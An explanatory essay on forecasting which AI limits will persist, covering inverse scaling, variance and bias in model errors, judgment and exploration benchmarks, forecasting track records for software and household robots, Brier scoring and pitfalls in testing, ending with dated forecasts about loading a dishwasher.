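OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself. For a task of n steps, each right with probability q, that logarithm is

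log(qⁿ) = n · log q

The logarithm of qⁿ changes steadily as q improves, even while qⁿ is too small to tell apart from zero on a chart. Forecasting from this logarithm requires problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, since zero has no logarithm. The method therefore works poorly for abilities that no current model has shown, which are the ones people most want to forecast.

Scores on multiple-choice tests also depend on the wrong options, a problem Schaeffer and colleagues examined in a 2024 paper. A model gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 0.30 to 0.40, but raises one wrong option from 0.25 to 0.45. It gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the smaller model did. Such reversals often average out over many questions,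 and Bu and colleagues found a regular curve for HellaSwag. But scores on a given test may not follow the trend in the loss.

### When more scale made results worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, invited people to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and eleven tasks won. One asked the model to finish a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models more often wrote the usual ending, presumably because they had learned the saying better but had not yet learned to put the instruction first.

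Some of these trends reversed in larger models. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei and colleagues tested the same eleven tasks on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. On six tasks, accuracy fell as models grew and then rose again at the largest sizes, while on four it kept falling. Declining trends, like rising ones, can therefore end. The models in the original contest were too small to show this.

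Longer reasoning can also make reasoning models less accurate. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which this happens, such as simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. The researchers designed these tasks to find what triggers the effect, so the results don't show how common it is. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. Accuracy also hardly fell on the tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which suggests that larger models and longer reasoning fail for different reasons.

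### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what kind of errors remain as models improve. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that comes from answers changing between runs. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error due to variance.

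The researchers took at least 30 samples per question, mostly from 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned longer. Among the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones were more accurate at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisier.

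The share of error due to variance can rise without the model becoming less reliable. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and a model gives the wrong one with probability w. Under squared error, one of the paper's measures, bias² is 2w² and variance is 2w(1 − w). The total error is 2w, so the share due to variance is 1 − w. If a better model lowers w from 0.8 to 0.2, the error falls by three quarters while the share due to variance rises from 20% to 80%. The trend on hard questions may partly reflect this effect.

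On easy questions, most errors eventually disappear, leaving a few questions that the model gets wrong every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on *Humanity's First Exam* fit this pattern.

For each question, Hägele and colleagues also compared runs with longer reasoning than usual to runs with shorter reasoning. Errors in the longer runs were much less consistent, and improvement can't explain this because accuracy was about the same. A confused model may write more, so the long reasoning may be a symptom of confusion rather than the cause of the inconsistency. When the researchers deliberately allowed more reasoning, variance's share of the error fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

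Averaging E answers from o4-mini cut the variance by a factor of E and left the bias unchanged, so a limit caused mostly by variance can shrink without new training. Reducing bias usually requires better training, a different model or an outside check.

### Work without a quick check

A researcher who picks a project may not find out for a year whether it was a good choice. Reinforcement learning is harder to use on such work than on coding or mathematics, because success is vague or slow to confirm. Kinniment and colleagues at METR included some tasks of this type in their November 2026 update.

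One task was to design new tests of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored the designs and considered none useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier, so a design can presumably pass the bar without being worth using.

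Another task was to judge philosophical arguments, and models did worse than people. METR lists a dataset made for this purpose among the tests for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which contains 951 critiques of written positions and experts' ratings of each critique's strength, correctness and clarity.

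In one example, someone tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. They argue that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated the strength of this objection between 0 and 0.1 out of 1, because the first premise only reports what someone believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise. Claude Opus 4 missed the difference between reporting a moral belief and making a moral claim, and rated the objection 0.9.

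More capable models generally did better on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues found that reasoning before answering didn't typically help. This fits the idea that a model can't reason its way to good judgment as it can to the correct product of two numbers. However, their experiments used models from 2025.

The writer Benjamin Todd thinks people mistake models' weaker performance on such work for slow improvement. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026), he estimates that models will match experts on this dataset in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. He also cites a benchmark of realistic legal work, on which GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. He thinks work that is slow to check takes longer to train on, but that the same methods apply and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over.

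The legal benchmark is good evidence of change, but the dataset of arguments is weaker evidence. One person, Emery Cooper, made about two thirds of the ratings, so matching the experts largely means agreeing with her. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a model might score well by recognizing writing styles, because critiques written by models are mostly weak and long ones by the researchers are almost always strong.

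METR's other results partly support both views. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. So judgment lags behind coding, but the ratings for designing tests rose within a year. Faisal notes that with so few judgment tasks, it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

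### Trying things out

Some problems require an agent to experiment before it knows what will work. *BuilderBench* (2025) introduces a set of such problems, in which an agent uses a simulated robot arm to build structures out of cubes. Ready-made routines pick up and place the cubes, so the agent needs ideas more than dexterity. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, by Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, reports that agents built on three of the strongest models available in March 2026 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) all failed the hard tasks.

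In one task, a robot has to place two cubes side by side on top of a third, forming a T. Each cube is 4 cm wide, so the center of each upper cube is 2 cm from the middle of the lower one, exactly above its edge, and a slight nudge tips the upper cube off. If the robot first turns the lower cube by 45 degrees, that cube's corners reach 2.8 cm from the middle, which leaves a margin of about 8 mm.

Claude Opus 4.6 had three attempts and could keep notes between them. It guessed that the two upper cubes might hold each other up, and missed the option of turning the lower cube.

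Another task was to position two cubes in mid-air, which the robot can do by stacking them and holding both in its gripper. The model guessed that there was an invisible platform, even though the cubes had ended up on the ground in its first attempt.

Ghugare and colleagues suspect that exploration is the main bottleneck. The agents kept choosing the move they expected to solve the task immediately, and almost never made a move just to learn something. But they had only three attempts, each with a time limit, which also discouraged experimenting. They worked from written coordinates, without pictures. Poor spatial reasoning might explain some failures, though the agents did solve easier tasks with up to nine cubes.

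A simulator can generate and check millions of attempts, so developers could train models on building tasks quite cheaply. Ghugare and colleagues expect that someone may saturate their benchmark by using such training to cover its tricks in advance, and that they could then invent new tasks on which the same approach fails. They will be right about the new tasks if the training teaches a model particular tricks rather than a general habit of experimenting. A fair test would use new structures that require ideas absent from the training tasks.

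### Four tests for a limit

These cases suggest four questions to ask about a current weakness.

*Is there plentiful training data?* Robot movements are harder to collect than multiplication examples, because somebody has to record them, while a program can generate as many multiplications as needed. Videos of people made a large difference to Figure's robot. Plentiful data isn't always enough, though. GPT-3 had many solved multiplications to learn from and still failed on larger ones.

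When success is easy to check, developers can use the check in reinforcement learning and users can use it to reject bad outputs. But the check has to measure the right thing. According to *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, METR found that many code changes that pass a popular benchmark's tests would not be accepted into the projects they were written for.

If more reasoning reduces an error, the model already has the necessary skills and mainly needs more steps to use them. Users can then reduce the error immediately by paying for more computation, and developers can train the model to use those steps better. If more reasoning doesn't help, the model may lack something that reasoning can't supply, such as an accurate view of a picture.

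A limit may lie in the equipment rather than the model. Even a perfect model couldn't turn a shirt right side out with a gripper too wide for the sleeve. One way to test for this is to have a skilled person use the same equipment. When Ge and colleagues did this, the person succeeded far more often than the best model, so the robot wasn't the main problem.

The next table applies these questions to eight limits. If the bottleneck is outside the model, the forecast is that scale won't help. Otherwise, the forecast is fast improvement if all of the first three questions get a clear yes, moderate if two do, and slow if fewer do. Rows are in bold where the forecast doesn't match the record.

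| Limit | Plentiful data? | Cheap check? | Does reasoning help? | Bottleneck in the model? | Forecast | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fast | Nearly solved |
| Long context | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Moderate | Finding facts largely solved, exhaustive work not |
| **Visual perception** | Yes | Yes | Barely | Yes | Moderate | **Fast in the strongest models** |
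| Run-to-run consistency | Yes | Often | Slightly | Yes | Slow | Slow for agents until mid-2026, faster since on short questions |
| **Dexterity** | No | Only in simulators | Sometimes | Partly | Slow | **Fast in simulators since September**, uneven on real robots |
| Control speed | Not the obstacle | Yes | No, it adds delay | Partly | Slow | Still far too slow for direct control of balance |
| **Judgment** | Little | No | Rarely | Yes | Slow | **Behind people, but clearly better within a year** |
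| Proof of very low failure rates | No | No | No | No | No help | Required number of trials unchanged |

The agreement on arithmetic is weak evidence for the tests, because the idea for them came partly from arithmetic. The three disagreements are more informative, and in each one the forecast was too pessimistic.

The question about reasoning was misleading for visual perception. It tests whether a model can fix an error while answering, but new training can still improve how the network processes a picture, as it probably did between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. So although a yes is a good sign, a no is only weak evidence about the next model.

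Dexterity is hard to train on real robots because data is scarce and results are hard to check. Simulators remove both problems, and Playground suggests that some labs have begun training their models in them. Progress may still be slow, as forecast, on tasks that involve soft objects or tight fits, which simulators model badly. Judgment has most likely improved because skills learned on checkable work carry over, as Todd argues, though the evidence comes from only a few tests.

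When a task lacks data or a way to check the work, developers can supply it, for instance by building a simulator or paying experts to grade the work. Either gap is therefore more a current expense than a permanent barrier.

The question about the bottleneck held up better, although only two rows depend heavily on it. A larger model doesn't react faster, and a more capable one needs just as many failure-free trials to support the same claim. Engineers got around both limits by changing the system. They used separate fast controllers for balance and, in Mohsenvand's arithmetic, a set of cases small enough to test in full.

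## How should forecasts of limits be tested?

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated what AI can do on a computer, while forecasts about home robots have usually been far too optimistic.

### Forecasts about digital work

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened, and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

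An earlier set of forecasts turned out better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people had forecast how 2025 would go, and their median answers about benchmarks were mostly close. The table combines both reviews with a forecast that Cotra made in January 2026:

| Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey median | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
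| Survey median | Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Cotra | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February 2026 |

The 421 people in the survey were not typical. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also forecast FrontierMath scores more accurately than Todd, who made his forecast months later but predicted a lower score than they did, for a date a year after theirs.

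When Cotra made her forecast, the best model's 50% time horizon was about five hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would pass 40 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. Faisal reported that by November, recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, which is the top of Cotra's original range.

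The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

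Todd gives two main reasons why his own forecasts were too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure that would last, so he often predicted a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points. When a model's score rises from 2% to 4%, it has doubled, and the same proportional gain from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%.

### Forecasts about robots

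For more than 40 years, people have been predicting that household robots would arrive within a decade or so. Bhamidipaty and colleagues plotted published predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive. In 1983, a Wall Street analyst told *Time* magazine that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005, South Korea's information minister predicted that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. A plot like this leaves out anyone who refused to name a date, so it probably makes past opinion look more optimistic than it was.

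Some newer predictions can soon be tested. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang claimed in January that humanoid robots would match human ability this year. Elon Musk has suggested that Tesla's humanoid could be on public sale by the end of 2027. Huang's prediction will almost certainly fail. Figure's humanoid completed only 56% of its chores in unfamiliar homes, and language models did worse on a new test called Robots' Last Exam, which covers ten real workplace settings and includes jobs such as making milk tea and working as a cashier. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on physical manipulation, according to Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

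Rodney Brooks has a much better record. He published a long list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every year since. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judges that they held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers had found them very pessimistic at the time. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared two of his robot predictions correct 18 months early. He had predicted that no robot would arrive before 2028 that could help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, or that could carry a package from a van into the house. By then he had seen no solid demonstration of either.

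Most of these predictions take the form "no earlier than", so they can be wrong in only one direction. "No earlier than 2028" fails if the robot arrives in 2027, but holds whether it arrives in 2029 or 2129. Brooks's record therefore shows that he has seldom been too pessimistic, but it gives little evidence of when the robots will arrive. A few of his predictions also have a latest date. He expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040, which could be wrong in either direction.

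### Do people misjudge the physical world?

These records suggest that people underestimate software and overestimate robots, although most of the digital forecasts were about test scores and most of the robot forecasts were about products in people's homes. Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people often confuse the different speeds at which technologies develop and spread. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years just to reach a solid demonstration in the laboratory.

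Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider world have a mixed record. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But respondents to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue of $16 billion a year, and Epoch AI puts the actual figure at $30.4 billion. So the use of a technology can grow faster than people expect.

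The forecasters also differed. Many of the dates for household robots came from industry and government officials, who often had a reason to sound hopeful. Company leaders were also the most optimistic group in Todd's comparison, so some of the contrast between software and robots may come from who made the forecasts.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a detailed story about the years up to 2026. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, finds that the story got a remarkable amount right about AI software but expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did. When Collier suggested that people with bold forecasts tend to underestimate how long physical projects take, Kokotajlo called the idea a myth and pointed out that he had also predicted no self-driving cars. That prediction now looks too pessimistic, at least for taxis, since Waymo's have driven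 more than 271 million miles. These two physical forecasts were wrong in opposite directions, so they don't establish a general pattern.

Robot skill did advance quickly in the fall of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as a model that was unusually good at using computers. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how, a week later, an OpenAI employee gave the model a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five tries it had painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Playground found that the best robot policies have improved several times faster since September than before. Few people had published dated forecasts of robot test scores, so there is no proper record to check, but the surprise at these results suggests that expectations had been too low, as they were for software.

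There is no sign of such a change yet for robots at work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. They are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Whether a robot can do a job in a test is therefore a separate question from whether anyone will employ it, and a good record on one is weak evidence about the other.

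### From a claim to a test

Someone who says that AI can't do a certain job may be right, but others can check the claim only if it is specific enough to fail. These steps make it specific:

1. Write down the task, the pass mark and the date. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of humanoid robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared to human hands beyond 2036. Most people will have a rough idea of what he means, but in 2036 two of them could look at the same robot and disagree about whether he was right. They couldn't disagree for long about whether it can button a shirt in under a minute. The wording should also specify the setting, the cost and how much help people may give.

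2. Test the strongest current models with good elicitation, and try more than one harness, because a failure may come from the first one.

3. Run many trials, repeat each task several times, and report pass^k as well as pass@1. On 19 software tasks that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably, according to Cotra. Either number alone would give a misleading picture.

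4. Use tasks the models haven't seen, and have people attempt the same tasks with the same equipment. The choice of people matters. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that the engineers METR timed were new to the software they worked on. Someone who knew it well might have needed a tenth of the time in some cases. Beating a newcomer and beating an expert are both meaningful results, so testers should report which one they measured.

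5. State in advance which result would refute the claim. Otherwise, the meaning of the claim can drift. When Brooks predicted that 50 large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, he meant cars that need no human help. Waymo's staff can give its cars instructions remotely, and he now counts such services anyway. His concession makes the prediction easier to refute, so it is a fair one, but people more often move the line in their own favor.

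6. Attach a probability, and score it when the date arrives.

### Scoring a forecast

A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

B = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium problems by December 2027. AI did solve one, so his score on that question is (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86. A single score isn't enough to tell bad judgment from bad luck, because events with a true chance of 7% do sometimes happen. Forecasters therefore average their scores over many questions.

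The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. If someone believes the probability is q but reports p, they should expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. Someone who privately thinks AI has a 20% chance of mastering a task should expect a score of 0.16 if they report 20%, and 0.20 if they announce that it will never happen.

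The Brier score, where lower is better, also penalizes overconfidence that a count of correct forecasts would miss. Suppose a skeptic gives each of ten abilities a 5% chance of arriving within a year, and three of them arrive. The skeptic was right about seven of the ten, but has an average score of 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Someone who gave each ability a 30% chance would score 0.21.

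### How a test can mislead

Even a careful forecast can be scored wrongly if the test is bad, and the most common fault is testing an outdated model. In August 2025, Anthropic's researchers checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could operate a robot dog by itself. It got stuck on the first step, connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7 later did everything the human teams had managed in the original experiment, about 20 times faster than the fastest team, though they add that models are still far from solving robotics. Less than a year passed between the two results, and a research paper can take that long to go from experiment to publication.

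The scoring of forecasts can also be distorted when the official result comes from an outdated or second-best model. The official 2025 result on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody had run Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 on it in time, and Epoch AI thinks one of them might have done better. If so, a forecast that looked almost exactly right was too low.

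A weak harness can hide a model's ability. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. When the model controlled the movements using what it saw, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a test of picking out the right object. When it had to rely on text descriptions and choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test. A researcher who had tried only the second arrangement might have concluded that the model was bad at controlling robots.

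Contamination, in which a model has already seen the test questions or their answers during training, has the opposite effect. Suppose a model can solve half of the problems of a certain kind, but has memorized the answers to 30% of the test. It will score 65%, and a limit may appear to have been overcome when it hasn't. Familiarity matters for robots even when they haven't seen the test itself. According to *Media Monitor*, MIT Technology Review found that leading robot models can perform complex tasks they have seen before, but are very likely to fail on anything outside their training data. It is therefore much better to test a robot in a new kitchen than in a familiar one.

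A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. Scores then have to level off, which can look like a limit even if models are still improving fast. Saturation can also make people think the underlying job is solved. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capability.

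Finally, researchers sometimes build a test out of tasks that models have failed. Such a test is useful for finding weaknesses, but it exaggerates how common they are, and later it exaggerates progress. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks. It tries each one once, fails about 200, and a researcher turns those 200 into a benchmark. The model's initial score on the benchmark is zero. If it tries the tasks again, it will solve about 160 and seem to have improved, even though it hasn't changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing tasks before seeing any results or, if that isn't possible, by retesting the original model and using its second score as the starting point.

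### Can AI load a dishwasher?

The claim worth testing is that AI cannot load a dishwasher reliably, because the claim that it cannot load one at all is already false. In the simulated test by Artificial Analysis, five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 attempts.

The observed success rate is 5/90, or 5.6%. With so few successes, the true rate could easily be higher or lower. A standard way to get a 95% interval is to keep every rate p for which the observed result is within 1.96 standard errors:

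|5/90 − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/90)

This gives a range of about 2% to 12%. The calculation assumes that the 90 attempts were independent and had the same chance of success, which isn't true.

Nine models made ten attempts each, and five of the 90 attempts succeeded, a rate of 5.6%. If the successes came from five different models, all nine may be about equally bad. If they all came from one model, its rate would be 50%, with an interval from 24% to 76%, and the overall rate would be a very poor description of the best model available. Even a model with no successes in ten attempts could have a true rate as high as 28%. Someone who wants to know whether AI can do the job needs the best model's result, and ten attempts are too few to measure it well.

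Each model's ten attempts were also connected, because the model started all of them from the same notes and code. A good or bad idea during practice would have affected all ten. In that respect, the test is closer to nine trials than to 90, and another round of practice could change a model's score considerably.

Pooling can also mix easy cases with impossible ones. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that when models average about 50% success on a group of software tasks, they always solve a third of them, sometimes solve another third, and never solve the rest. Kitchens may vary in the same way. Each model tried each room only once, so we can't tell whether it would succeed there again or calculate pass^k for that room.

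A dated forecast can deal with most of these problems:

*By December 31, 2027, at least one generally available language model will put the dish in the rack in at least 80 of 100 attempts at this simulated task. The model will practice from scratch five times. After each practice, it will make four attempts in each of five rooms it has not seen.*

The testers should also report the share of the 25 rooms in which all four attempts succeed. A result of 80 successes in 100 attempts would have a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 87%, far above what we would expect from current results for the models as a group. If every leading model stayed below 20 successes after developers had a year to train on similar tasks, that would be real evidence of a lasting limit. A result between 20 and 80 would leave the question mostly open. If nobody runs the test, the forecast should not be counted as right or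 wrong.

A probability of about 80% seems reasonable. A dish is rigid, success is easy to check automatically, and developers can run as many simulated attempts as they can pay for. Models have recently improved quickly on tasks with those features. The main reason for doubt is that placing a dish between the prongs of a rack takes precise contact, which has been one of the models' worst weaknesses.

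Success in a simulator wouldn't show that a robot can clear up after dinner, so that needs its own forecast:

*By December 31, 2027, a robot will load twelve used dishes into a dishwasher within 20 minutes, without breaking any, in at least 80 of 100 attempts spread over ten homes it has never been in. Nobody will control it remotely.*

The last condition is essential. For MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), a reporter had a humanoid from the company Tau clean an apartment while people a few miles away operated it. If a robot loads a dishwasher under remote control, that shows its hands are good enough for the task but provides no evidence about AI.

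This forecast should have a much lower probability, perhaps 25%. If a robot's errors are independent, it would have to succeed with each dish about 98.2% of the time to get all twelve right 80% of the time. Figure's robot succeeded with about 94% of toys in unfamiliar homes. Its failure rate per object would have to fall by more than two thirds, and putting a wet plate in a rack is harder than putting a toy in a basket.
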